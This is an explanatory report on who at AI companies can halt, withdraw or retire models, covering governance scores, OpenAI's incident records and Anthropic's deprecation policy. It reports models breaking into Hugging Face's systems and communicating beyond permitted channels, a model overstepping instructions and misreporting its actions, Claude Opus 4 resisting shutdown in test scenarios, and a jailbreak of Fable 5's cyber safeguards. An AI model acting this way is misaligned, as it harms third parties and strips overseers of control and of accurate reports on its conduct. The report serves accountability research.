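| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 75% | 0% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 75% | 25% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 75% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 50% or more | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 75% | 0% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 10% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 50% or more | 0% |
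| Magic | 11% | 10% | 50% or more | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 50% or more | 0% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 10% | 25% |

Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50 per cent on release decisions, the best result for any part of decision-making. The median score for having an executive risk officer was zero. Most companies had written down how they would approve a model but had not made any senior person responsible for its risks. Even for Anthropic, the researchers couldn't tell whether the Responsible Scaling Officer was meant to make decisions or challenge them.

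The median governance score was 20 per cent, but a company that copied the best existing provision on every governance criterion would have scored 75 per cent, the largest such gap in the four areas. OpenAI scored 90 per cent for having an advisory group, and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, scored 90 per cent for its management risk committee. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver each scored 90 per cent for oversight by a board committee. Anthropic scored only 25 per cent for board oversight, because it had no designated risk committee, but 75 per cent for having a further body, the LTBT, outside the board.

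The scores measure what a document contains, so an advisory group that meets once a year could score as high as one that meets every week. A company may also have good procedures that it never published. But companies have less reason to keep governance procedures secret than computer security procedures, because knowing which executive can withdraw a model doesn't help a thief. Staff may also struggle to invoke an unwritten right to stop a product if nobody else remembers it.

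The ranking's criteria describe what SaferAI would expect of a mature industry, so a low score partly reflects how new the field is. SaferAI also helped G42 write the framework that came third, as the study discloses.

The study by Stelling and colleagues does not score withdrawal separately. The nearest criterion is whether a company has a clear policy of pausing development if its safeguards fall short. No company scored above 50 per cent. The researchers noted that OpenAI promised to halt development at the Critical level but did not address removing a model already in use.

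### Six other developers

The next table is based on Stelling and colleagues' quotations and descriptions of six companies' 2025 frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so each entry needs checking against the current version. "None reported" means the study describes a procedure for releasing models or reviewing risk but mentions no power to withdraw a model.

| Company | Who takes part in decisions | Power over a model already in use |
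|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Unspecified "appropriate corporate governance bodies" review changes to the framework | None reported; safeguards "may be updated" after monitoring |
| Microsoft | Designated senior executives hold delegated authority over risk; there is also a Chief Responsible AI Officer with unclear duties | None reported; Microsoft retests models at least every six months |
| Meta | A leadership team | None reported; Meta monitors models in use to check its safeguards |
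| Amazon | Testers report a crossed danger threshold to the senior vice president for model development, the chief security officer and legal counsel | None reported |
| xAI | Unclear | xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" |
| G42 | A Frontier AI Governance Board of four: the Chief Responsible AI Officer, the Head of Responsible AI, the Head of Technology Risk and the General Counsel | None reported, though G42 has procedures for incidents |

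xAI, which scored only 10 per cent on release decisions, is the only one of the six whose quoted text mentions shutting a system down. The sentence is a weak one. It applies if the risks are "material and unjustifiable", and even then xAI only "may" act.

Amazon's entry is unusually precise, but it lists the people who receive a report. One of them is in charge of building the model, so they have the most to lose from a decision against it. The chief security officer has less at stake, but the quoted passage does not give that officer the power to stop anything.

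G42's committee is more promising for a customer who wants to know whom to call. Its four members are named, two of them work on responsible AI, and none runs a product. G42 shares its test results with the committee and with its executive leadership at least every six months. According to the study, the committee can plausibly advise and challenge management, but that is less than a right to withdraw a model against management's wishes.

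### How the two leaders' texts have changed

SaferAI scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced two months later, so the scores no longer apply to its policy. Some of Anthropic's marks came from provisions on emergency procedures and on removing a model as a last resort, which Anthropic has since dropped.

Other changes would probably raise its score. In 2025 Anthropic consulted the LTBT on policy changes and gave it the reports behind release decisions. The LTBT now has to approve some of those reports and can call for outside reviews. Anthropic has strengthened the checks on releasing models but removed most of what it had written about withdrawing them.

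The study scored OpenAI on its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. It considered only frameworks, so it gave OpenAI no credit for the power to halt releases, which the company had confirmed to the attorneys general two months before the study came out.

OpenAI's newer Frontier Governance Framework would probably score lower on governance than its Preparedness Framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group is responsible for judging whether safeguards are sufficient. Under the newer framework, the group's recommendations only inform OpenAI's reasons for accepting a risk. Material changes to the newer framework go to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but OpenAI's lawyers run the update procedure, and it does not require the committee's approval.

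## Who decides in practice, and how to find out

A board can have the right to overrule its staff and still follow their advice almost every time, because the staff know facts that the directors don't. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modelled this difference between the right to decide and effective control in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997).

### When the board knows less than its staff

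The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who works for the principal. Suppose the principal is an AI company's board and the agent is its safety staff. They have to choose how to respond to a faulty AI product, for example by adding a filter, restricting some users or withdrawing it. Each side would prefer one of the options but can't tell which without studying the case. At least one option is so bad that picking blindly would be worse than doing nothing.

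If the board learns enough to judge in 20 per cent of cases and the staff do in 90 per cent, there are three possible outcomes:

- The board is informed and makes its own choice, in 20 per cent of cases.
- Only the staff are informed. They recommend what they prefer and the board accepts it, in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases.
- Neither is informed and nothing changes, in 0.8 × 0.1 = 8 per cent of cases.

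The board could refuse the recommendation in any of the 72 per cent. It accepts because the staff want roughly what it wants, so their choice is on average better than doing nothing. The 8 per cent is harmless before a release that needs the board's approval, because the model stays off the market, but after release it leaves a faulty model on sale.

The obvious remedy is for the board to study more cases itself, but Aghion and Tirole point out that staff who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate. Suppose the staff's chance of being informed is proportional to the share of cases the board leaves to them. If the board now learns enough to decide 60 per cent of cases itself, the share left to staff halves from 80 to 40 per cent, and their chance of being informed halves from 90 to 45 per cent. The staff's choice then prevails in only 18 per cent of all cases (0.4 × 0.45). In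 another 22 per cent (0.4 × 0.55), neither the board nor the staff knows what to do, nearly three times as often as before.

Whether the board gains from this depends on how closely the two sides agree. Suppose the board values its own preferred option at 100 and the staff's preferred option at 100*a*, where *a* is between 0 and 1. Ignoring the time directors spend, the board can expect 20 + 72*a* if it mostly leaves the staff alone and 60 + 18*a* if it studies more cases. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.74, and above that the board does better to let the staff investigate.

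Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates gain real authority when their superiors are overloaded or a decision is urgent. Both conditions are likely when a fault turns up in a model that millions of people use.

Several of the model's assumptions fit AI companies badly. In the model, each side learns either everything or nothing, but test results usually leave some doubt. The two sides also learn independently in the model, whereas directors mostly read what their staff write. If the board understood only cases that the staff also understood, the staff's choice would prevail in 70 per cent of cases instead of 72. The change would matter more in the other 20 per cent, where the staff could influence the board through what they put in their reports.

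The model treats the staff as a single agent whose recommendation always reaches the top, but in a real company a warning can stop at any of several teams. The model also leaves out the engineers who must carry out the order, and it assumes that pay can't align the agent's wishes with the principal's. But employees who own shares may have the same financial reason as the directors to keep a product on sale.

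Nobody has published such percentages for an AI company, and an outsider can't work them out by counting how often a board overrules its staff. A board that never overrules its staff may agree with them or may know too little to object. The staff may also propose only what they expect the board to accept.

### Two formal requests for delay

On paper, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of models. According to the transcript as quoted by Not For Private Gain, he added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or more data before its final review, which had also caused delays. He said there had been no pushback when the committee used its authority.

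This sworn testimony from a participant makes it hard to argue that the committee simply approves whatever management sends it. The informal delays may be more revealing than the formal ones. A release that needs the committee's review has to wait while members ask questions, so they can slow a launch without voting against it. By asking questions, they were also improving their own chance of being informed, in Aghion and Tirole's terms.

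Kolter doesn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Management's lack of pushback could mean that it respects the committee, or that the delays did the company little harm. Both requests also concerned models awaiting release, so they don't show whether management would agree as easily to a request about a product already earning money.

Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit has staff dedicated to helping the SSC, whose members are all part-time. A committee without its own staff has to get most of its evidence from the people it oversees. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both of OpenAI's boards, described the public benefit corporation as the part of OpenAI that ensures safety and the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization".

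### The unnamed decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's September 2026 decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to trace. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained publicly that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to OpenAI's researchers. Neither account identifies who made the decision.

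A later explanation to British MPs was no more specific. LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* quotes Tom Duff Gordon, an OpenAI vice-president for policy, as saying "we found it didn't refuse enough". "We" could mean the testers, the executives or the whole company.

Under the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decisions, and that designee could have been Jain. The SSC could also have halted the release. Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's nonprofit board on 9 September, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, less than three weeks before the announcement. No published account connects him with the decision, though the timing is suggestive.

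The framework's procedure may not have applied. Its danger thresholds concern what a model can do, while the faults Jain described were overstepping instructions and misreporting actions. "The bar" may have been a separate standard with a different person in charge.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning OpenAI appears to have made it without government involvement. He credits the company for it but argues that no private firm should have the final say, since users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The more immediate problem for customers is that, unless they know who made this decision, they can't tell whether the same person or body will be there to make the next one.

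### The decisions before and after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI has published much more about its decisions in the summer of 2026, when models it was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main sources are its technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), both dated 26 August.

| Date | Who acted | What they did |
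|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Noticed a model communicating and using the internet in ways OpenAI had not allowed |
| 27 June | On-call response staff | Linked a security alert to a test run and advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5 July | Incident responders | Took a compromised internal service offline |
| 7 July | Not named | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | Incident responders | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after a new alert |
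| 20 July | Not named | Told Hugging Face of the likely connection and blocked the test from running |
| 25 July | Not named | Stopped all training and use of the main model involved |

The most serious part of the breach happened between 11 and 13 July, after the tests had resumed. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not know its models were responsible until a week later. On 17 July, before it knew this, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

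The on-call staff "advised" on 27 June, but the technical report does not specify whom they advised or whether anyone more senior considered the question. The run continued, so in practice their advice was the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff themselves determined that the test did not need to stop.

According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand on 5 and 6 July that the models had been communicating with one another, or why it mattered. A team elsewhere in the company had noticed some of this activity about six weeks earlier. The leaders may have had the authority to keep the tests off, but they lacked the evidence that would have given them a reason to. OpenAI does not name anyone as having approved the restart.

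Senior executives received regular reports once OpenAI had grasped the scale of the incident, on 19 July at the earliest. It is less clear when the SSC found out. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quotes a spokesperson on 24 July as saying that the committee was overseeing the review, so it knew by then. The same sentence is on a disclosure page that OpenAI (2026) first published on 21 July, but OpenAI may have added it later, because Fortune described the statement as new on 24 July. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

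The outside investigation does not fill these gaps. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, and they concentrated on the models' behaviour. That period excludes the observation in May, the advice on 27 June and the response on 19 July. The public has only OpenAI's word for those decisions, although much of what it admits is embarrassing and therefore more believable. But its two documents differ slightly. OpenAI concedes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, and in the summary that they "should have".

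OpenAI now plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause activity, isolate systems and approve a restart, which suggests that not everyone knew the answers in June. The run continued then because the staff saw no need to stop it. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, doubt about a severe alert leads to a pause. That gives staff authority to stop a research run, but nobody has yet published a record of how the rule works when a pause would be expensive.

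### The dispute over the Preparedness team

Just after the incident, OpenAI reorganised the people who assess severe risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and divided the work among senior staff in existing teams. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and noted that OpenAI described the change as streamlining. On 18 August TNW added a denial from an OpenAI spokesperson: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times did not withdraw its story.

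Both sides describe separate leaders for biological risk and cybersecurity, and the spokesperson added a third area, AI self-improvement. All of them report to Jain. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic in February to run preparedness, moved to work on the implications of self-improving AI. The two sides disagree mostly about whether specialists who report to the same person but work in different teams still count as a team.

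There is a reasonable case for the change, because specialists who work beside the engineers may hear of problems sooner, while a central risk team can end up filing other people's warnings and forgetting them. But an engineer who reports to a product team may find it harder to say that the product should not be released. Somebody also still has to combine the separate findings into one judgment, and on OpenAI's account that person is now probably Jain.

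If so, Jain has considerable authority over releases, regardless of the chief executive's role in the framework. Altman could overrule a recommendation, but he would need another source of information to know when he should. This is an inference from an organisation chart that is only a few months old. The first major test of the new arrangement came in early August, when OpenAI decided to slow work on its next model after finding that the model's cyber capabilities had reached the critical threshold. TNW noted that OpenAI had not said who made that decision.

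### General Motors and the decision nobody owned

At General Motors (GM), specialists and committees dealt with a deadly fault for about a decade before anyone ordered a recall. The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut engine power and disabled the airbags. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014, when it linked 13 deaths to the fault. Its compensation fund later accepted 124 death claims.

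GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken so long. According to his 2014 report, engineers knew when the Cobalt went on sale in 2004 that it could stall. They classified this as a matter of customer convenience, partly because they did not realise that a stall would also disable the airbags. Under that classification the problem was not treated as urgent, so the engineers could reject possible repairs because of their cost and the time they would take.

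The problem passed through one committee after another. Witnesses told Valukas that they had raised it and proposed a solution, but the proposal never got past some group. He could not identify a decision-maker and concluded that no single person had owned any decision. Employees had names for these habits. In the "GM salute", people crossed their arms and pointed at others to show that the responsibility was someone else's. In the "GM nod", everyone at a meeting agreed to a plan and left with no intention of carrying it out.

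At GM, a committee of executives had formal authority to order a recall, but it did not consider the switch until 17 December 2013. It asked for more analysis and ordered the recall on 31 January. Most of the delay came before the case reached the committee, in groups that could study the fault or refer it to somebody else without having to decide on a recall. OpenAI's late-May warning also failed to reach the right people, but that delay lasted weeks rather than years.

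A Wisconsin state trooper's report could have explained part of the problem much earlier. While investigating a fatal crash in 2007, he connected the position of the switch with the airbags' failure to open. GM had his report in its files, but the people investigating the airbags did not use it. Some employees also told Valukas that they took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any, so even the minutes would not have shown who had decided what.

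Valukas's law firm had worked for GM for years, and critics doubted his conclusion that the most senior executives had not known about the fault. His findings about the committees are more reliable, since they draw on many interviews and documents and reflect badly on GM. The company dismissed 15 employees and put one vice-president in charge of vehicle safety worldwide.

### Finding the person behind "we"

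It is better to study one past decision, such as a delayed launch or a suspended feature, than to ask "Who decides at this company?", which is too broad to research and which a company can answer by sending a copy of its policy. The questions to ask are who first knew of the problem, who recommended a response, who chose it, who carried it out and who could have reversed it. At GM these would have been different people, and some questions would have had no answer.

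| Record | What to look for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Charters and policies | Who has the right to decide, and who can reverse a decision | Practice may differ |
| Job advertisements and staff pages | Reporting lines, and whether the post "approves" or only "advises" | Titles and teams change quickly |
| Incident reports | Times, the people informed, and actions with no named actor | The company usually chooses the scope |
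| Testimony | Names and events that the company hasn't published | Witnesses cover only what they are asked |
| Securities filings | Responsible executives and board committees | Lawyers write them to limit liability |
| News reports | Insiders' accounts and denials | Many may repeat one source |

Incident reports are the documents most worth reading closely. Where a sentence such as "evaluations resumed on July 7" leaves out who acted, a reader can ask the company who did. According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI has begun to publish accounts of its models' misbehaviour more quickly, sometimes before it has fixed the problem. The first set covered six incidents and gave the dates on which OpenAI discovered them. The time between discovery and the company's first response shows how long a warning took to have any effect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*,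 published in November 2026, has a section on its current procedures for incident response and disclosure.

Kolter testified under oath, and lawyers could cross-examine him. Witnesses before a British parliamentary committee usually don't take an oath, so Duff Gordon's remarks deserve somewhat less weight. More evidence about the Hugging Face incident may come out. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general had sent OpenAI a subpoena and that other states had asked the company to preserve documents.

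A company listed on an American stock exchange must describe its board's role in overseeing risk. Its annual report must also identify the management positions or committees responsible for cybersecurity risk and explain how they inform the board. These rules don't require the company to say who can withdraw a dangerous model. But if the report lists the chief information security officer as responsible for cybersecurity, that officer is a sensible person to ask about a model that can break into computers.

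Readers need to trace news reports to their sources, because many of the stories about GPT-6.1 Astra rely on the same statement from Jain and the same Wall Street Journal report, and so don't independently confirm each other. Summaries can also omit denials. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database, states as fact that OpenAI dissolved the Preparedness team and leaves out the company's response.

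After reading the records, a customer or journalist can put these questions to the company:

1. Who can cut off customers' access to a model at three o'clock on a Sunday morning without asking anyone? Who can do it if that person is unreachable?
2. When did someone last use this power, in earnest or in a drill, and how long did it take?
3. Who can overrule a decision to stop, and has anyone done so?
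4. Who has to approve a restart, and what evidence must they see first?
5. Which warnings must reach the board or its safety committee, and within how many hours?
6. If the people responsible disagree or don't reply, does the model stay on or go off?

A company may refuse to name employees, for their safety or privacy, but it can still give their job titles. "Our safety teams work together closely" does not answer any of the six questions. The answer to the second question is the most useful, because a company that has practised a shutdown knows who gave the order and whether it worked. Without that practice, a company may describe its policy truthfully and still be wrong about what would happen.

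The reader then has to judge how far to trust the result. Four grades are enough.

| Grade | Evidence needed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Established | Records from the time or sworn testimony name the decider, and a separate investigation agrees | A committee of GM executives ordered the ignition-switch recall |
| Probable | One well-placed source describes the decision, especially under oath or against its own interest | The SSC formally requested two delays; OpenAI's on-call staff advised against stopping the run |
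| Possible | The written rules point to someone, but no account confirms it | Altman or someone he designated decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Unknown | The evidence points to nobody in particular | Who approved the restart of OpenAI's tests on 7 July |

Each part of a decision needs its own confidence grade. It is established that Jain publicly explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, but only possible that Jain made it. A spokesperson's seniority shouldn't raise the grade, since companies often choose whoever can best explain a decision. An admission that damages the company can raise the grade, but a claim that makes the company look good shouldn't get a higher grade until someone else confirms it.

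The grade also needs a date. Someone who correctly worked out in June 2026 that Scandinaro ran OpenAI's preparedness work would have been asking the wrong person by August.

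## Who decides when an older model is retired

Developers usually retire a model on a date they have announced in advance. Anthropic's public schedule, *Model deprecations*, lists 20 versions of Claude retired since November 2024. Anthropic gave at least 60 days' notice of each retirement and recommended a replacement. It had to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 temporarily on government orders in June 2026, but the schedule lists both as active, with retirement no sooner than June 2027. Unlike that suspension, retirement is normally final.

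Companies tend to remove a model much earlier in its life when the reason is a fault. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI rolled back a version of its o4-mini model in June 2025, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected a rise in flagged content.

### Why developers stop serving old models

A model has to occupy memory on specialised chips to answer requests, and other models then can't use that memory. Anthropic wrote in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. Suppose a popular model runs on 1,000 machines and has a million users, while its predecessor has only 1,000 users left but needs 20 machines to answer promptly at any hour. The old model then uses 20 times as many machines per user.

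A shortage of machines, as well as the cost of running them, can lead a company to retire a model. Anthropic says in its schedule that it retires old models to make capacity available for new ones. OpenAI gave a similar reason when it dropped two little-used models, o3 and GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT in 2026. In an email to developers that year, reproduced in *Deprecation notice*, it also mentioned reliability and a simpler choice of models.

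A customer who pays for dedicated computing capacity may be able to keep using an old model after its shutdown date. On its current deprecations page, OpenAI offers this only "in some cases" and invites developers to ask its sales team about it.

### How much notice customers get

Businesses usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send it requests. Both companies publish a retirement schedule for API customers. A model starts as "active" and becomes "deprecated" when the company announces its retirement. A deprecated model still works, but customers should move to another one before the retirement date, after which requests to it fail.

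Anthropic also publishes a date before which it does not expect to retire each active model. For Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, that date is 9 November 2027. The schedule lists these dates as tentative, so they are closer to forecasts than promises, and less firm than the notice periods.

| Service | Stated minimum notice | Recent examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude API | 60 days | Opus 4.5: 60 days, ending 22 January 2027 |
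| OpenAI API, generally available models | 6 months | GPT-5: 6 months, ending 11 December 2026; GPT-4o: 3 months, ending 14 January 2027 |
| OpenAI API, specialised and image models | 3 months | GPT Image 2: 3 months, ending 10 February 2027 |
| OpenAI API, preview models | None fixed; possibly 2 weeks | GPT-5.5 Cyber Preview: nearly 3 months, ending 1 February 2027 |
| ChatGPT | Announced model by model | o3: 90 days; GPT-4.5: 30 days; GPT-4o: 15 days |

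Anthropic has given at least its minimum notice for every retirement, and some earlier models got much more. Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 each got about six months. Every retirement announced since December 2025 has come with 60 to 62 days' notice, so a customer who had planned on six months would have had only about two.

OpenAI's published minimum of six months' notice is specific enough for customers to check, and OpenAI appears to have broken it for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. On 14 October 2026, it announced that both would leave the API three months later. The policy allows a faster timetable for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI's page lists no such reason. A user of its developer forum complained about a shutdown "without required notice". The complaint is justified unless OpenAI counts these models as specialised variants, which would be odd for two of its main ones.

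People who use ChatGPT directly get less certainty. After a model is retired, ChatGPT continues their old conversations with a newer one. Organisations may get extra time. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep GPT-4o in the custom versions of ChatGPT they had built until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after other ChatGPT users lost it.

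### The removal, return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. GPT-4o had been the default model for most ChatGPT users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that there was no notice period. The API was unaffected, and subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan kept the old models.

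In VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more*, a spokesperson explained that users would no longer have to pick a model for each task. In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, an interview for The Verge, Heath asked Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, whether cost was the motive. Turley said it "definitely wasn't a cost thing" and that the aim was simplicity. If his account is right, the first removal was an exception to the usual economics.

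Some users complained that the change had broken their workflows. Others missed GPT-4o's warm manner, and a few compared losing it to losing a friend. On 8 August Sam Altman wrote on Reddit that the company would restore GPT-4o for Plus subscribers and watch usage to decide how long to support it. Four days later he promised "plenty of notice" before any future retirement. Turley told Heath that OpenAI would want to give people a heads-up. In Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*, Altman admitted that "we definitely screwed some things up in the rollout".

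OpenAI (2026) made the second announcement on 29 January 2026, giving users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that newer models now had the qualities people had liked in GPT-4o, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day. That figure was low partly because OpenAI offered GPT-4o only to people paying at least $20 a month and made them select it from a submenu for every new chat.

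OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were scrapping GPT-4o partly because its potential for harm was hard to contain, according to people briefed on the decision who are cited in *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by To Vima. OpenAI left this reason out of its announcement. A California judge had recently consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. If the report is correct, OpenAI withdrew the model partly because of the harm it could do, but presented the decision as an ordinary retirement. The lawsuits gave it an obvious reason not to publicize that motive.

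### What the protests achieved

The protests of August 2025 gave GPT-4o's users six more months with the model. OpenAI says the users' feedback also shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The second round of protests, which included petitions with more than 20,000 signatures, did not change the retirement date.

In August the backlash had surprised OpenAI, and Turley said he would love to keep GPT-4o if there was no major reason to remove it. By January the company had newer models to offer and was defending lawsuits, and staff had planned how to announce the retirement. Some of the pressure also came from people who wanted the model removed. A support group for people with chatbot-related delusions called the retirement overdue, and lawyers suing OpenAI said their cases had pushed it to act.

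The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of failing to give "plenty of notice". OpenAI gave fifteen days' notice, which looks short compared with the six months in its policy for API customers. But Altman had never said how many days "plenty" meant, so the company can claim that he kept his word. Protesters would have done better to ask him for a number in August, when OpenAI was most eager to please.

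It is harder to establish who made these decisions. Altman announced the return, so he probably approved it. Turley discussed both the removal and a future notice policy as things he was working on, which suggests that the product team normally prepares retirements and Altman can overrule it. It is not known who decided on the final retirement. The announcement lists only "OpenAI" as its author, and the Journal report mentions unnamed officials. Sources' *OpenAI's 4o Valentine's breakup* reports that Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, talked about users' attachment to AI in a podcast that week, but that doesn't connect her with the decision.

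### Anthropic's promises about retired models

Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral for Anthropic's Claude 3 that drew about 200 people to a San Francisco warehouse on 2 August 2025. Three months later, Anthropic made two promises about the models it retires.

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of every publicly released model, and of every model it uses significantly inside the company after making the commitment, for at least "the lifetime of Anthropic as a company". This means it could bring a model back later. It has also committed to interviewing each model when it is deprecated, recording any preferences the model expresses about future models, and keeping the transcripts with a report on how people used the model. Anthropic expressly does not promise to act on those preferences.

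Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Users lose models they value, and researchers lose the chance to study them. Retirement may also create a safety risk. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued against its own replacement and, when it had no other options, took harmful actions to avoid shutdown. Anthropic hopes that models will behave better if retirement gives them less to object to. The last reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have experiences or preferences that matter morally.

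Anthropic first tried the interview on Claude Sonnet 3.6, which was broadly neutral about its retirement. The model asked for a standard interview process and more help for users attached to particular models. The company then wrote a standard protocol and published a support page.

Anthropic went much further with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says the company kept the model available to paying users of its Claude app, and to API customers on request. Opus 3 had also expressed interest in sharing its "musings" outside conversations with users, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter for at least three months. Staff review the essays before posting them but do not edit them. The company said it was not committing to similar steps for every model. It has since retired seven more, including Opus 4, the model whose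 resistance to shutdown it had used as an example.

### How binding the promises are

The promise about weights binds Anthropic for an unusually long term, but only while the company exists. If Anthropic failed or another firm absorbed it, the promise could lapse just when somebody might want to sell the weights or delete them to save money. Anthropic also decides what counts as "significant" internal use.

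The company can revoke either promise without anyone outside it agreeing. Changes to its safety framework require a board vote, but the page with these commitments has no amendment procedure, remedy or responsible officer. It is also unclear who could complain about a breach. Users and researchers are among the intended beneficiaries, but none of them is party to an agreement. The models are also intended beneficiaries, if they have interests at all, but they can't object once they have been retired.

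For almost four months, until February 2026, Anthropic's promise to keep model weights could also have conflicted with its old pledge to delete weights it couldn't protect from theft. The preservation page makes no exception for such weights.

Outsiders would also struggle to detect a breach. Anthropic committed to preserving its interview reports but didn't commit to publishing them, so outsiders can't check whether all seven later retirements produced one. They can't confirm that the old weights still exist either.

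Even so, Anthropic will probably keep both promises, because they cost it little. It describes preserving weights as a "small and low-cost first step". The low cost makes the promise weaker evidence of how much Anthropic values its old models. Continued access to Opus 3 is better evidence, since it uses machines that could run newer models. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, praised the steps as beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies but wanted practical ways to keep using old models. Most attached users want this too, but Anthropic has said only that it hopes to offer it at "some point".

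Neither the commitments nor the schedule identifies the team that chooses retirement dates or the person who approved the exception for Opus 3. A customer can ask Anthropic's support team for help with moving to a new model, but has no named person to ask for more time.

### Release needs more approval than retirement

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 under its safety and preparedness frameworks before launch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, the company also had internal and external testers attack the model and collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. The two-sentence notice of the model's retirement from ChatGPT in October 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, gives no reason for the retirement and doesn't name anyone.

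GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar history. OpenAI spent several weeks looking for weaknesses in it, according to the company's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), and began offering it to paying ChatGPT users on 9 July. On 23 November, the company announced that it aimed to remove the model from ordinary chats on 23 December, less than six months after its release.

The approval steps in both companies' safety frameworks cover releasing models and accepting their risks. Neither company has published a comparable procedure for retirement, such as one requiring a committee's consent or a report on who would be affected. Some of this difference is sensible, because a release can give millions of people access to a dangerous capability, such as help building a weapon, and retiring a model doesn't create that risk.

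But retirement can also hurt people, mostly those who depend on the model. A business may find that the recommended replacement handles its documents differently, and both companies leave the testing to the customer. The Journal report quotes a former family therapist who feared that losing GPT-4o could lead some users to suicide, though nobody has shown that it did. Still, a company that expects such reactions could reasonably have someone outside the product team review the date and the support offered before it announces a retirement.

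Anthropic switched off models on six dates in 2026, so some of its staff have the technical access to shut down a model and practice doing so, which could help in an emergency. But they had at least 60 days to prepare each time, and these retirements are not evidence that the same staff could act on their own authority if a model became dangerous overnight.

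## When governments, cloud hosts or customers control access

Anthropic has at least once had to switch off models within hours because of a decision that began outside the company. It released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and both were offline by Friday night. The two share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, for finding weaknesses in software before hackers did.

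### The demand and the order

The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a host of its models, found a jailbreak that got past Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Amazon told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on Thursday 11 June, during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called officials.

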